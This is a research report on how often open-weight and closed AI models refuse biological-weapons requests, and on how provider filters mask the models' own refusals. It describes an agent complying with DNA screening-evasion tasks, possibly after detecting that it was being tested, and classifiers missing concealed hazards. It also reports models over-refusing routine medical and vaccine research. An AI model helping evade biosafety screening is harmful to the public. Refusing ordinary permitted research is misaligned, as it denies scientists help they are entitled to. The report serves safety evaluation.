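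These scores could be as much as 14 points too high when compared with SecureBio's, so it is safest to read Glimmer's as between 63% and 77% and Beam's as between 50% and 65%. The full 14-point deduction may be too large, since GLM-5.2's score changed so little.

When Marshall and colleagues retested four closed models in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95.0% of the dangerous prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.5%, Grok 4.20 68.0% and GPT-5.5 52.3%. Glimmer's refusal rate is therefore probably similar to those of leading models from Google and xAI, and higher than GPT-5.5's even after the full deduction. Beam's is probably about the same as GPT-5.5's or somewhat higher. Both models refuse much less often than Anthropic's most cautious models.

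The closed models' scores include blocks by outside filters and may have changed since July, so this comparison doesn't show how well each developer trained its model. SecureBio runs every model with identical configurations for its live dashboard. Scores for Glimmer and Beam from that process would be much better evidence than any adjustment to Reflection AI's figures.

### Beam with tools

In conversation, Beam refused 62.9% of BioTIER's catastrophic prompts and 67.3% of its dual-use prompts. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that Beam is stricter about the most dangerous topics, as SecureBio thinks a model should be. Obvious cues may partly explain this. Marshall and colleagues found that 62% of the dual-use prompts involve a pathogen or toxin on an official control list, compared with 33% of the catastrophic ones.

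Beam behaved very differently as an agent, working through tasks in many steps with software tools. Reflection AI tested it on Screening Evasion, a SecureBio benchmark in which an agent tries to get hazardous DNA sequences past suppliers' safety checks on orders. Beam had three attempts at each of ten tasks, and none of its responses counted as a refusal. BioTIER's catastrophic group includes 23 prompts on getting around such defences, so SecureBio considers this a subject that every model should refuse.

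Beam's average score on the task was 27.9%, eleventh of the 13 models. Reflection AI attributes this to inconsistent choices and execution, so the low score reflects failed attempts rather than reluctance. On a related DNA-design task that also has many legitimate uses, Beam refused once in 28 completed attempts.

The two refusal rates aren't fully comparable. The agentic tests counted only an explicit statement of unwillingness as a refusal, while BioTIER also counts generic answers as refusals. Ten tasks is also a small sample. These differences may exaggerate the contrast, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

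Beam may have complied because it detected that it was being tested. It searched its workspace for files about the task or the evaluator but found nothing that would have helped. A model might be less likely to refuse if it classifies an exercise as artificial.

Another possible explanation is that Beam's two teacher models handled different kinds of work. A DNA task that involves writing code is much like the agentic teacher's work, so Beam may have behaved more like that teacher.

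Reflection AI also tested Beam on harmful agentic tasks, which involve using tools, in 11 other categories such as fraud and violence. Beam never took the unsafe action in fixed scenarios, but it complied 14.5% of the time when a simulated user kept pressing it over a longer exchange. The company left biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons out of this test, partly because realistic simulations were difficult to build. Beam's refusals of biological requests in conversation are therefore poor evidence of how it will handle such requests when it has tools.

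### Independent tests of other models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one of the same models, GLM-5.2, for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so no outside host could affect the result. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. The American models had their usual filters on, which probably widened the gap. Reflection AI's general safety test also placed GLM-5.2 ahead of Kimi K2.6 and both DeepSeek V4 models on biology.

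The independent evidence for Kimi K3 is less direct. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) found that an unfiltered copy with reasoning turned off refused 86.5% of unsafe prompts and only 4.0% of benign ones on XSTest, a general refusal test. K3 has working refusal training, so its low BioTIER score doesn't mean that Moonshot AI ignored safety altogether. CAISI has also published preliminary results for K3, but they concern its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

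### Open weights or developers' choices?

Neither weight access nor a lack of biological knowledge can explain the differences in refusal among these 13 models. All 13 scored between 48.3% and 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and several of the higher scorers rarely refused. The three models that refused most often are all American, but so is Nemotron 3 Ultra, which refused far less often.

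The leading developers all have a link to safety work on closed models. OpenAI and Meta both make closed models with strong biological safeguards, and Reflection AI adapted one of OpenAI's training methods. Most other developers of open-weight models either have not trained their models to refuse this range of biological questions or have decided that the models should answer them. Low refusal therefore results mainly from developers' choices, not from open weights themselves.

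Publishing the weights could still influence those choices. A developer that expects users to strip out refusals has less reason to spend money on them. It also can't exempt verified virologists from refusals. But neither reason applies to closed models, and in SecureBio's tests the closed models from Mistral AI and Alibaba refused about as rarely as their open-weight ones. At those two companies, the low refusal rates probably have more to do with general policy than with the decision to publish weights.

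## Whether the model or the service around it refuses

Muse Glimmer and Beam seem to refuse about as often as several leading closed models, but the closed models' scores include requests blocked by filters. Comparing the effects of training alone requires knowing how often each closed model would refuse without its filters, which few tests measure directly. OpenAI has let SecureBio test several models with the filters off, and changes to providers' filters during 2026 give some indirect evidence. Filters account for most refusals at some companies and perhaps few at others, and their share can change within weeks.

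### How filters hide the model's own refusals

Besides the classifiers that screen requests and answers, some closed providers use linear probes, small detectors that look for signs of dangerous content in the model's internal activity. According to LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the API reports all of these as the same kind of block, so an outsider usually can't tell which one acted. A private copy of an open-weight model has none of these layers unless its owner adds them. Without them, its refusals come from its training and any effect of the tester's own instructions.

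Suppose a closed service refuses a share R of the dangerous prompts, and its filters block a share F. The model itself refused the remaining R − F. Nobody outside the company knows what it would have written in reply to the blocked prompts. It might have answered all of them or refused all of them, so its own refusal rate M could be anywhere in the range

R − F ≤ M ≤ R.

If a service refuses 80% of prompts and its filters block 60%, the model's own refusal rate is between 20% and 80%. If the filters block nothing, the model's refusal rate equals the service's.

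Training can't produce more refusals than the whole service does, so the service's refusal rate is an upper limit on the model's own rate, even when F is unknown. GPT-5.5's service refused 52.3% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts in July 2026, so the model alone presumably refused no more than that. Muse Glimmer, Meta's open-weight model, refused between 63% and 77%, after allowing for differences between testers. Glimmer therefore has a higher model-level refusal rate on these prompts than GPT-5.5, as long as Reflection AI didn't test it through a host with a filter. For Anthropic's most cautious models, the upper limit is about 95%, which is too high to show much about how often the models themselves refuse.

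### GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers off

The most direct evidence comes from SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026. OpenAI supplied several variants of the same model. Some had full production safeguards, others had the biological classifiers turned off, and a "railfree" variant had neither classifiers nor trained refusals. SecureBio ran them on Advanced Screening Evasion, which tests whether an AI agent can get DNA sequences past suppliers' safety checks.

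| Configuration | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Railfree | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first variant | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated variant | 100% |
| Production safeguards (three configurations) | 100% |

SecureBio reported its preliminary findings to OpenAI on October 30 and received updated launch candidates on November 6, so the fix took about a week. Classifiers blocked every request to the production versions throughout. Anyone who tested only those versions would have seen every request refused, even though the first variant of the model hardly ever refused this task by itself. If OpenAI had published that variant's weights, private copies would have refused almost none of these requests.

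The 2.1% figure somewhat exaggerates how compliant the first variant was, because in some cases the variant replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but kept helping. SecureBio accepts that this reduces the direct risk but warns that a user could apply the same help to a harmful sequence. The behaviour resembles the safe completions that OpenAI trains its models to give. That training may have caused it, but this is a guess.

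How OpenAI restored the refusals affects whether a published copy of the weights would include them. Further training would put them in the weights, where they would remain until someone removed them. A standing instruction in the system prompt would produce the same score in this test but wouldn't come with the weights. SecureBio classes the refusals as model-level, which fits training better.

Model-level refusals matter for closed models too. SecureBio points out that a jailbreak could get past the classifiers, and that OpenAI could turn them off for trusted users. In either case, refusal would depend mostly on the model's own training.

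### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

The first GPT-6.2 variant almost never refused, unlike OpenAI's earlier models. With classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra had refused every request in the same test, as had the launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol, which SecureBio describes as refusing the task outright. OpenAI's training had therefore produced this refusal in at least two earlier models.

By comparison, the open-weight model Beam refused none of its 30 attempts at SecureBio's Screening Evasion tasks. Different teams ran the two tests, which may differ in version and difficulty, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap between 0% and 100% refusal. OpenAI's training can clearly produce a refusal on these tasks that Reflection AI's did not. But the first GPT-6.2 variant was nearly as permissive as Beam, so a closed developer can also release, or nearly release, a model without that refusal.

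Screening evasion is a narrow task, however, and a model that recognizes it once will probably refuse it every time. Results on varied direct requests can be quite different. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every screening-evasion request without filters, but SecureBio found that the product, after its limited release in June 2026, refused 66% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts and answered 99% of the harmless ones. By the upper limit above, Sol's training accounts for refusing at most 66% of the dangerous prompts, about the same as Reflection AI's score for Beam.

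OpenAI's own tests give some further evidence about GPT-6 Astra's training. The company reports each score twice, once as measured and once with refusals counted as correct. If refusals count as wrong in the first score, the difference between the two is the share of questions the model fully or partly refused.

| Test | Score as measured | Score with refusals counted as correct | Share declined |
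|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 55.8% | 63.1% | 7.3% |
| Common published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 4.0% |
| Tacit knowledge across the stages of making a biological threat | 63.3% | 90.0% | 26.7% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 15.0% |

Astra declined most often on the test closest to weapons work and least often on routine published protocols, which is what a developer would want from refusal training. OpenAI attributes large jumps in some of these adjusted scores mostly to safety training, so the refusals probably come from the model rather than the service around it. The questions test knowledge and don't ask for help with an attack, so low refusal rates in the table aren't necessarily failures.

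OpenAI also reports that SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra in four forms: a pre-release checkpoint, a railfree checkpoint and two safeguarded configurations. The railfree form scored 72.8% on Advanced Screening Evasion, and SecureBio later measured 69.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra's railfree form. A refusal protects people only if the model has some skill at the task, and these scores show that the safeguarded models could often have done the work they declined.

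### Changes between May and July 2026

Marshall and colleagues repeated BioTIER on four closed models on July 2, 2026, five to seven weeks after the first runs. They used the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, May | Dangerous prompts refused, July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | +0.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28.0 points |
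| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 points |

Chance can't explain the three large changes. Because the prompts were the same, the only random error comes from a model answering differently on different runs. With ten runs of 398 prompts each time, the standard error of the change is at most

√(2 × 0.25 / 3,980) ≈ 1.1 percentage points.

Even the smallest of the three changes is about eleven times that.

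Gemini's change is the most informative because the type of refusal changed as well. None of its refusals in May were API-level blocks, but almost all of its refusals in July were. SecureBio takes this as a sign that Google added a filter or made one stricter, without changing how the model itself behaves.

If so, the May score measures Gemini's training alone, unless Google had a filter that returned ordinary-looking refusals. That score, 45.5%, was close to the 47.1% gpt-oss-120B scored in June. The models themselves refused about equally, but in July Gemini was 26 points ahead. This is the clearest case in BioTIER's results of a filter creating a gap between a closed model and an open-weight one.

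The July score is very weak evidence about Gemini's training, since the model's own refusal rate could be anywhere from near zero to 73.5%. If the model hadn't changed, the new filter was blocking nearly every prompt Gemini used to refuse by itself, plus the equivalent of about 111 more.

The filter seems to have had little effect on responses to BioTIER's harmless prompts, where all four models stayed within about 2 points of their earlier scores. Marshall and colleagues take Gemini as evidence that more protection doesn't have to make a model less useful. That conclusion is reasonable for these prompts, but many of them are conceptual questions. RefusalBench's practical protein-design prompts would be a harder test, but its Gemini results date from May, probably before the change.

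Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.5 moved the other way. Each drop was spread across many topics, so it doesn't look like a decision to allow one particular subject. The providers may have loosened their filters to reduce false alarms, but any reduction would hardly show up in BioTIER because both models already answered at least 95% of the harmless prompts.

The average for the four closed models barely changed, from 72.0% to 72.2%, while Gemini rose from last place to second. Comparisons between groups may therefore be more reliable than comparisons between two models, though with only four models, the changes could have cancelled out by chance. GPT-5.5's lead over gpt-oss-120B's June score shrank from 20 points to 5 solely because GPT-5.5's score fell. In July, someone with access to all four closed services could have got answers to around 60% of the dangerous prompts from at least one of them, and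 the total would have been the same without Claude Opus 4.8.

SecureBio's regular tracking found more changes in the autumn. Grok 4.7's refusal rate on dangerous prompts fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% in early November. Claude Opus 5.5's refusals of harmless questions dropped sharply within a week. SecureBio attributes both changes to differences in API-level blocks. Filters had therefore caused at least 19 percentage points of Opus 5.5's over-refusal, or about 28 of the 144 harmless prompts. This fits Anthropic's November statement that it had continued to reduce false positives from its safety classifiers.

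Grok also shows how hard it is to generalize about a company. LatchBio attributes the earlier Grok 4.6's refusals mainly to the model's intelligence, and says input classifiers and system flags played a smaller part than in other models it had assessed. The next version's score changed when its filters changed. xAI may have changed its approach between versions, or the two groups' prompts may have triggered different safeguards.

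### Anthropic's uniform refusals

Claude Opus 4.8's steady score could come from stable training or a stable filter, and the score alone doesn't show which. RefusalBench has more evidence about Anthropic's models, but that evidence is easy to overinterpret.

Weidener and colleagues report that 99.8% of the strict refusals by Anthropic's models were coded as based on safety policy. They take this as a sign that the refusals were a few standard messages produced somewhere along the access path, not the result of reasoning about each case. The coding is weak evidence for that, because judges assigned it after reading the replies, and a model that had thought carefully about every prompt could still refuse each one for safety policy reasons.

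Their test of different system prompts is somewhat better evidence. Across 36 research prompts, changing the system prompt shifted the refusal rates of two Claude models by at most 6.7 points, and those of three models from other companies by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A filter that looks mainly at the user's request would explain the small shifts in the Claude models. But so would training that makes a model respond consistently whatever the system prompt says, and a model that already refuses most of the prompts has less room to refuse more.

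The strongest evidence that the service refuses is that every Anthropic refusal in RefusalBench's set of openly harmful requests was a filter block. This shows that filters were active, but it doesn't mean that the model's training was weak. When filters block every request, the model's own refusal rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

All four Anthropic models in RefusalBench are heavily protected. Two other Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, refused far less often on BioTIER, so a customer doesn't get uniform refusals just by using the company's service.

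The comparison between Claude and open-weight models depends heavily on whether Claude's refusals come mostly from filters or from training. If they come mostly from filters, Claude's training might be no better than that of Muse Glimmer or gpt-oss-120B. If they come mostly from training, Anthropic has achieved a level of refusal in the model itself that no open-weight developer has matched. Testing the protected models with classifiers off, as SecureBio did for OpenAI, would settle the question.

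### Can a host protect an open-weight model equally well?

A host can put classifiers around an open-weight model. Moonshot AI's own service for Kimi K3, for example, had an active filter. A smaller host probably can't afford to build a biology classifier and would have to use a freely available one.

LatchBio tested six such classifiers by themselves, with no main model behind them. It took 73 tasks from its benchmark BioSecBench-Refusal, 33 of which contained a concealed biosecurity hazard and 40 of which were legitimate research. Each classifier judged every task three times, and the majority verdict counted. These are the results for the four classifiers with published rates for both kinds of task:

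| Classifier | Hazardous tasks caught | Legitimate tasks blocked | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 24% | 28% | about −3 points |
| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | 9% | 12% | about −3 points |
| Shieldstral (Mistral AI), strictest setting | 24% | more than 50% | below −26 points |

A negative number means that the classifier blocked legitimate research more readily than hazardous work. Llama Guard 4 was the only one of the four to do clearly better than that, and it blocked 22 of the 40 legitimate tasks. The other two classifiers, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, blocked 14 and 11 of them. (LatchBio also gives Nemotron an overall accuracy of roughly 28%, but the two rates in the table imply about 52%, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

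Shieldstral gives each request a score and lets the host choose the cutoff, but LatchBio found no cutoff that made it effective. Hazardous tasks scored 0.005 on average, and legitimate ones scored 0.072. Given one task of each kind at random, Shieldstral rated the hazardous one as worse only about 41% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Llama Guard 4 often blocked hazardous tasks under the wrong category. It has a category for weapons, including biological ones, which it applied 34 times to legitimate research and three times to real hazards. It flagged most of the hazardous tasks it caught as misuse of computer code. A host would have trouble relying on these blocks, because the classifier seems to react to the presence of code or data files and could easily miss a hazard described in plain words.

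The test is harder than screening direct requests. All the hazards were concealed, many tasks included long stretches of sequence data, and the classifiers were built mostly to detect general harms. A classifier that misses a concealed hazard might still catch someone who openly asks for a weapon. Closed services from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI also tended to refuse routine tasks more often than hazardous ones in BioSecBench-Refusal, so the results don't show that private classifiers would have done better on the same material.

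Still, the false alarms alone would be a serious problem for a host, because most biologists would switch to another one. gpt-oss-120B answers nearly all of BioTIER's harmless questions, but with Llama Guard 4 in front of it, the service would block more than half of the legitimate research tasks in LatchBio's set.

A hosted open-weight model could in principle be as well protected as a closed one. OpenAI's classifiers blocked every screening-evasion request to GPT-6.2 Astra, so a classifier built for biology can work very well on a well-defined danger. An open-weight developer could build one and offer it to hosts with the model. A host that depends on today's general-purpose open classifiers probably can't match a well-protected closed service on subtle hazards. Determining how well those classifiers handle direct requests would require testing them on prompts like BioTIER's.

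### What a fair comparison needs

The basic requirement is to test both models with and without filters. The two scores without filters compare the training, and the two scores with filters compare what users encounter. The difference between one model's two scores is what its filter adds. BioTIER comes close to providing three of the four scores for one pair of models:

| Model | Filters off | Filters on |
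|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 45.5% (May, no reported blocks) | 73.5% (July) |
| gpt-oss-120B (open-weight) | 47.1% (June, assuming an unfiltered host) | Still needed |

The May and June scores alone suggest that the two models refuse about equally. When Gemini's July score is compared with gpt-oss-120B's June score, the closed model looks far more cautious. Both conclusions are correct, but they are answers to different questions.

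The fourth score depends on which filter the host uses. A tester could use a popular host's usual filter, which would show what its customers get. Putting the same classifier in front of both models would reveal more about the models, because any remaining difference would have to come from them.

A tester needs the developer's help to turn off a closed model's filters. OpenAI's arrangement with SecureBio shows that this is practical, but those tests mostly took place before release, and GPT-6.2 Astra changed drastically in a week, so the released version should get the same test. For the open-weight model, the tester should run a private copy and record its exact version. That result will stay valid for as long as people use those weights. The closed service needs repeated tests, preferably starting on the same day as the open-weight test.

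All four tests need harmless prompts, because a filter can raise the refusal rate by blocking more of everything. Direct requests and agentic tasks need separate scores, because GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the two differed so much. The two BioTIER scores for gpt-oss-120B differ by 14 points, so the graders, token limits and rules for empty replies also have to match. Saving each reply, along with any block the API reports, would let other researchers check which layer refused.

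Testing a version of each model without guardrails would also be useful, because it would show how much dangerous knowledge the refusals withhold. Two models could refuse equally often but differ greatly in how much of this knowledge they have.

Developers could supply part of this evidence by publishing biological refusal rates with filters off alongside the rates for the finished service. OpenAI already runs its general safety tests on GPT-6 Astra without system-level safeguards, so it would mostly need to add a set of direct biological requests to those tests.

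## Tests with a stated purpose or a hidden hazard, and reports from researchers

Direct requests are the easiest dangerous requests to recognize. But users often give a reason for their request, and in laboratory work the hazard may be in a data file that the model has to analyse. High refusal rates on direct requests are a poor guide to how models respond in either situation. In one 2026 test, models complied more than twice as often when a request came with a research purpose. In another, most closed services refused legitimate research more often than tasks with a concealed hazard.

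### The effect of a stated purpose

The clearest evidence on stated purpose comes from a test of terrorist misuse in general, not only biology. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the results on July 1. The organisation, a London non-profit that counters terrorist activity online, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed. Each prompt was a single message in English, with no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal. This pilot covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse the organisation has catalogued.

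The testers wrote three versions of each request with the same technical content. One stated a harmful aim, one gave no aim, and one claimed a research purpose. Models complied with 17% of the openly harmful versions and 42% of the research versions.

Full refusals made up 57% of all responses. The next largest group, at 15%, opened with a refusal but then complied in a hedged way. A program that looked only for refusal phrases at the start of a reply, like the one that scored RefusalBench's openly harmful requests, could have counted both groups as refusals and put the refusal rate as high as 72%.

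Two of the open-weight models were copies that other people had modified to remove their refusals, and these lower the average. Assuming every model gave about the same number of responses, the other 25 fully refused about 61% of the time.

When a stated purpose changes a model's response, that isn't always a flaw, at least in biology. A virologist's honest explanation and an attacker's false one can be word for word the same, so training can't teach a model to tell them apart from the text alone. If the model ignores the explanation, it will refuse real virologists, and if it accepts the explanation, it will help some liars. Checking credentials helps a closed provider only up to a point, since some of the people whose work Anthropic disrupted in 2026 were researchers, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

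The pilot's 17% and 42% are averages over all 27 models, so they don't show whether the stated purpose affected closed models less than open-weight ones. RefusalBench allows a rough comparison for biology, because Weidener and colleagues used both openly harmful requests and dual-use prompts with a research context. The four Claude models refused every prompt in both sets, while the open-weight Nemotron 3 Super and GLM-5 refused most of the openly harmful requests but few of the research prompts. However, the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar drop. The two sets also ask for different things, and answering the research prompts is often right, so these drops reflect the whole request, not just its stated purpose.

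### Is weight access the dividing line?

Tech Against Terrorism concludes that "open versus closed was not the dividing line". Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. The two stripped copies and two Mistral models ranked lowest.

This ranking is decent evidence that an open-weight model can do well. It is much weaker evidence that the two groups do equally well on average, because four closed models are so few. Suppose refusal rates within each group have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is realistic given how widely models differ on BioTIER. The standard error of the difference between the group averages is then

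30 · √(1/4 + 1/23) ≈ 16 percentage points.

In a pilot of this size, a real gap would have to be over 30 points to stand out clearly. The pilot could easily miss a gap like the one in RefusalBench, which was about 18 points on openly harmful requests when each developer was counted once.

The ranking may also reflect more than refusals. Tech Against Terrorism argues that the severity of a model's help matters more than how often it declines. If the ranking accounts for severity, a weak model could rank well partly because its answers are poor. Its rank would then suggest that it poses less risk for now, but not that its developer had trained it well.

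The pilot's published results have no separate refusal rate for biological weapons. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons, edged weapons and buying firearms. Because rates differ so much between weapon types, the overall refusal rate of 57% can't be used as an estimate for biological weapons. Each model gave only about 90 responses across 26 kinds of misuse, so a biological rate for any single model would be based on only a few responses, even if the pilot had published one.

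The ranking partly matches those in BioTIER and RefusalBench, where Claude is also near the top and Mistral's models are near the bottom. Developers' general attitude to refusal therefore seems to carry over from one kind of misuse to another.

### Hazards that the wording doesn't reveal

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. LatchBio later used its tasks to test open classifiers. In the published example, the routine task names a snake toxin but resembles antivenom research, while the hazardous task sounds ordinary until the agent examines the attached data.

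They ran the tasks on ten closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Six of the models ran in two harnesses (the software that gives a model access to files and tools), which makes 16 configurations. Each configuration attempted every task three times.

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones, and Claude Opus models refused most often on both. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, so its discrimination was negative, and a model that never refused anything would have scored better on that measure. The gap between the two refusal rates widened as the biosafety level of the work rose from 1 to 3.

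There are two reasons not to read this as total failure. Wintermute and colleagues don't regard every refusal of a routine task as an error, since the tasks are dual-use and developers may reasonably set different limits. They also gave many routine tasks alarming vocabulary and kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous ones, so a safeguard that relies on vocabulary was bound to do badly. The same safeguard might do very well on direct requests, where the wording usually reveals the danger.

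Most refusals came from the providers' filters. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model refused another 4% after reasoning about them, or about one in fifteen of the tasks that reached it. Because the blocked tasks never reached the model, its own refusal rate on the full set could be anywhere from 4% to 44%.

Across the 16 configurations, the refusal rates on routine and hazardous tasks had a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the surface text triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a high correlation mainly shows that some services are stricter than others on everything. For example, if three services refused 10%, 40% and 70% of routine tasks and 5%, 35% and 60% of hazardous ones, the correlation would be nearly perfect. It would be exactly the same if the two sets of numbers were swapped,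 although every service would then have positive discrimination, refusing hazardous tasks more often than routine ones. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is better evidence that wording is the trigger.

The 16 configurations aren't independent either, as half of them use one of four Claude models. (About a tenth of the 5,136 runs also produced no usable result. Wintermute and colleagues counted those runs as not blocked, so the true refusal rates may be slightly higher.)

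In a second version of the test, the agent had to judge whether a task should go ahead, without doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when they were given the work to do. Wintermute and colleagues see some promise in this, though they call the estimates preliminary. However, in one configuration of the judging version, GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of routine tasks, well above the 4% for ordinary requests, so asking a model to look for danger may mostly make it more suspicious.

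The benchmark includes no open-weight models, so it can't show whether they would do better or worse. Filters account for much of some closed services' lead on direct requests, but in this benchmark they gave limited protection against concealed hazards. I expect the gap between closed and open-weight models to be smaller on such tasks, but testing that would require running both on the same set.

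### Refusals that do track the biology

*BioFirewall* (2026), another test of closed models, found a very different pattern. It asked three Claude models for safety verdicts on 844 records containing toxin or benign sequences. A model could decline to engage, or it could examine the sequence and either allow it or label it hazardous.

| Model | Declined to engage, toxins | Declined to engage, benign | Toxins called hazardous, when the model engaged |
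|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% | 2.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 declined requests involving toxins more than eleven times as often as those involving benign sequences. The model or the service around it must therefore respond to the biology or to cues that go with it, so vocabulary alone can't explain how closed services refuse. The results probably differ from those of BioSecBench-Refusal because that benchmark deliberately paired alarming words with legitimate work.

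When the models did engage, they missed most of the toxins. *BioFirewall* points out that declining to engage is a policy response that happens to correlate with hazard, and it doesn't establish that the model screened the sequence. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 are therefore safer in use than their explicit judgments would suggest, but neither would be much use to a laboratory as a screening tool. Haiku 4.5's only adverse decision in the test was to reject a benign sequence because of invalid characters.

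Models can also refuse a whole type of work. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested whether models could use protein-design tools, with ten runs of each of nine tasks. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused every run, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused none. GPT-5 had answered at least 98% of BioTIER's harmless questions and a quarter of its dangerous ones, so a protein engineer could not have predicted from either score that GPT-5 would refuse all of these tasks. Sonnet 4's lack of refusals is less surprising, because Anthropic released it without the ASL-3 protections.

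### A filter that blocked almost all biology

Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 shows that a provider that can't separate dangerous requests from harmless ones may block harmless ones too. In July 2026, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* found that the model refused ordinary medical-exam questions in subjects such as anatomy and physiology. It also refused to diagnose standard cases of inherited metabolic disease from a list of symptoms.

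The study could not establish from outside whether Anthropic's biology classifier caused the refusals. The refused questions looked nothing like the content the classifier was supposed to target, and refusals were far more frequent than Anthropic's reported average of under 5% of sessions. A high refusal rate in this test is compatible with that average, which covers sessions on all subjects. If only 4% of sessions involved biology, a filter that blocked all of them would affect only 4% of sessions, but a test made up entirely of biomedical questions would trigger it constantly.

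The classifier is the likely cause, based on Anthropic's own account. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026), the company says it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. It then rewrote the classifier's rules, took advice from experts and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't, so Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

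The system passes a blocked request to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological ability but may still answer it. A grader given only the final text could record an answer from Opus 5 as compliance by Fable 5, or as a refusal if it detects the switch. Neither label fits well, because the user got help, but not the help that the provider considered most dangerous.

Open-weight models don't usually refuse harmless questions, as Marshall and colleagues and Reflection AI both found with BioTIER's harmless prompts. They are often the more reliable choice for a biologist with an ordinary question, largely for the same reason that they are less cautious with dangerous questions.

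### Reports from researchers

Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, drew on an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal* and reported that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak. If a safeguard delayed the people responding to an outbreak, it did serious harm of the kind that a benchmark of harmless questions is meant to predict.

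Constantin doesn't give the questions, the version of Claude or the effect on the CDC's work. It is also unclear how the researchers accessed Claude. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* reports that the CDC's parent department cut off access through its own systems after President Trump declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The cutoff apparently came before the outbreak. The researchers might have used personal accounts or another company's product, possibly with different filters.

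An anonymous comment in the online discussion *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* makes a filter block more plausible. The commenter had asked about hantavirus in the United States and quoted a notice that Claude Sonnet 4.6's "safety filters" had flagged the chat, with an offer to continue with the older Sonnet 4. Nobody has verified the comment, and it comes from a member of the public, but it is consistent with Sonnet 4.6's high refusal rate on BioTIER.

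A researcher in Nigeria describes a similar problem in *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*. The federal government had asked for vaccines against Lassa fever, and the researcher wanted help choosing parts of the virus for a vaccine to target. ChatGPT and Claude restricted what they would provide. DeepSeek helped, and the project went on to the next laboratory stage. The researcher supports safeguards but worries that they place a heavy burden on people who study diseases endemic to poorer countries. The account doesn't include the prompts or model versions, so readers can't tell from it how differently the three would treat the same question today.

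The best-documented case is a small comparison by two biologists, Constantinides and Quick (2026). In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, they asked several models to research how a common method removes human cells from patient samples before DNA sequencing. This is routine diagnostic science. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 answered, as did the open-weight models Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

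Quick wrote the question and graded the answers. Opus 5 scored 75%, and the open-weight models scored between 60% and 85%, depending on the model and how much reasoning it used. The open-weight answers cost between 4 and 99 cents each, compared with $2.15 for Opus 5. The two biologists therefore missed out only on an answer from the model that refused.

This comparison covers only one question, the grades are one expert's opinion, and the ranking could easily change with another topic. It does show that Opus 5.5 refused a legitimate question that open-weight models could answer well, so the problem exists, but it can't show how common the problem is. SecureBio's October test, in which Opus 5.5 refused most of BioTIER's harmless prompts, is better evidence of that.

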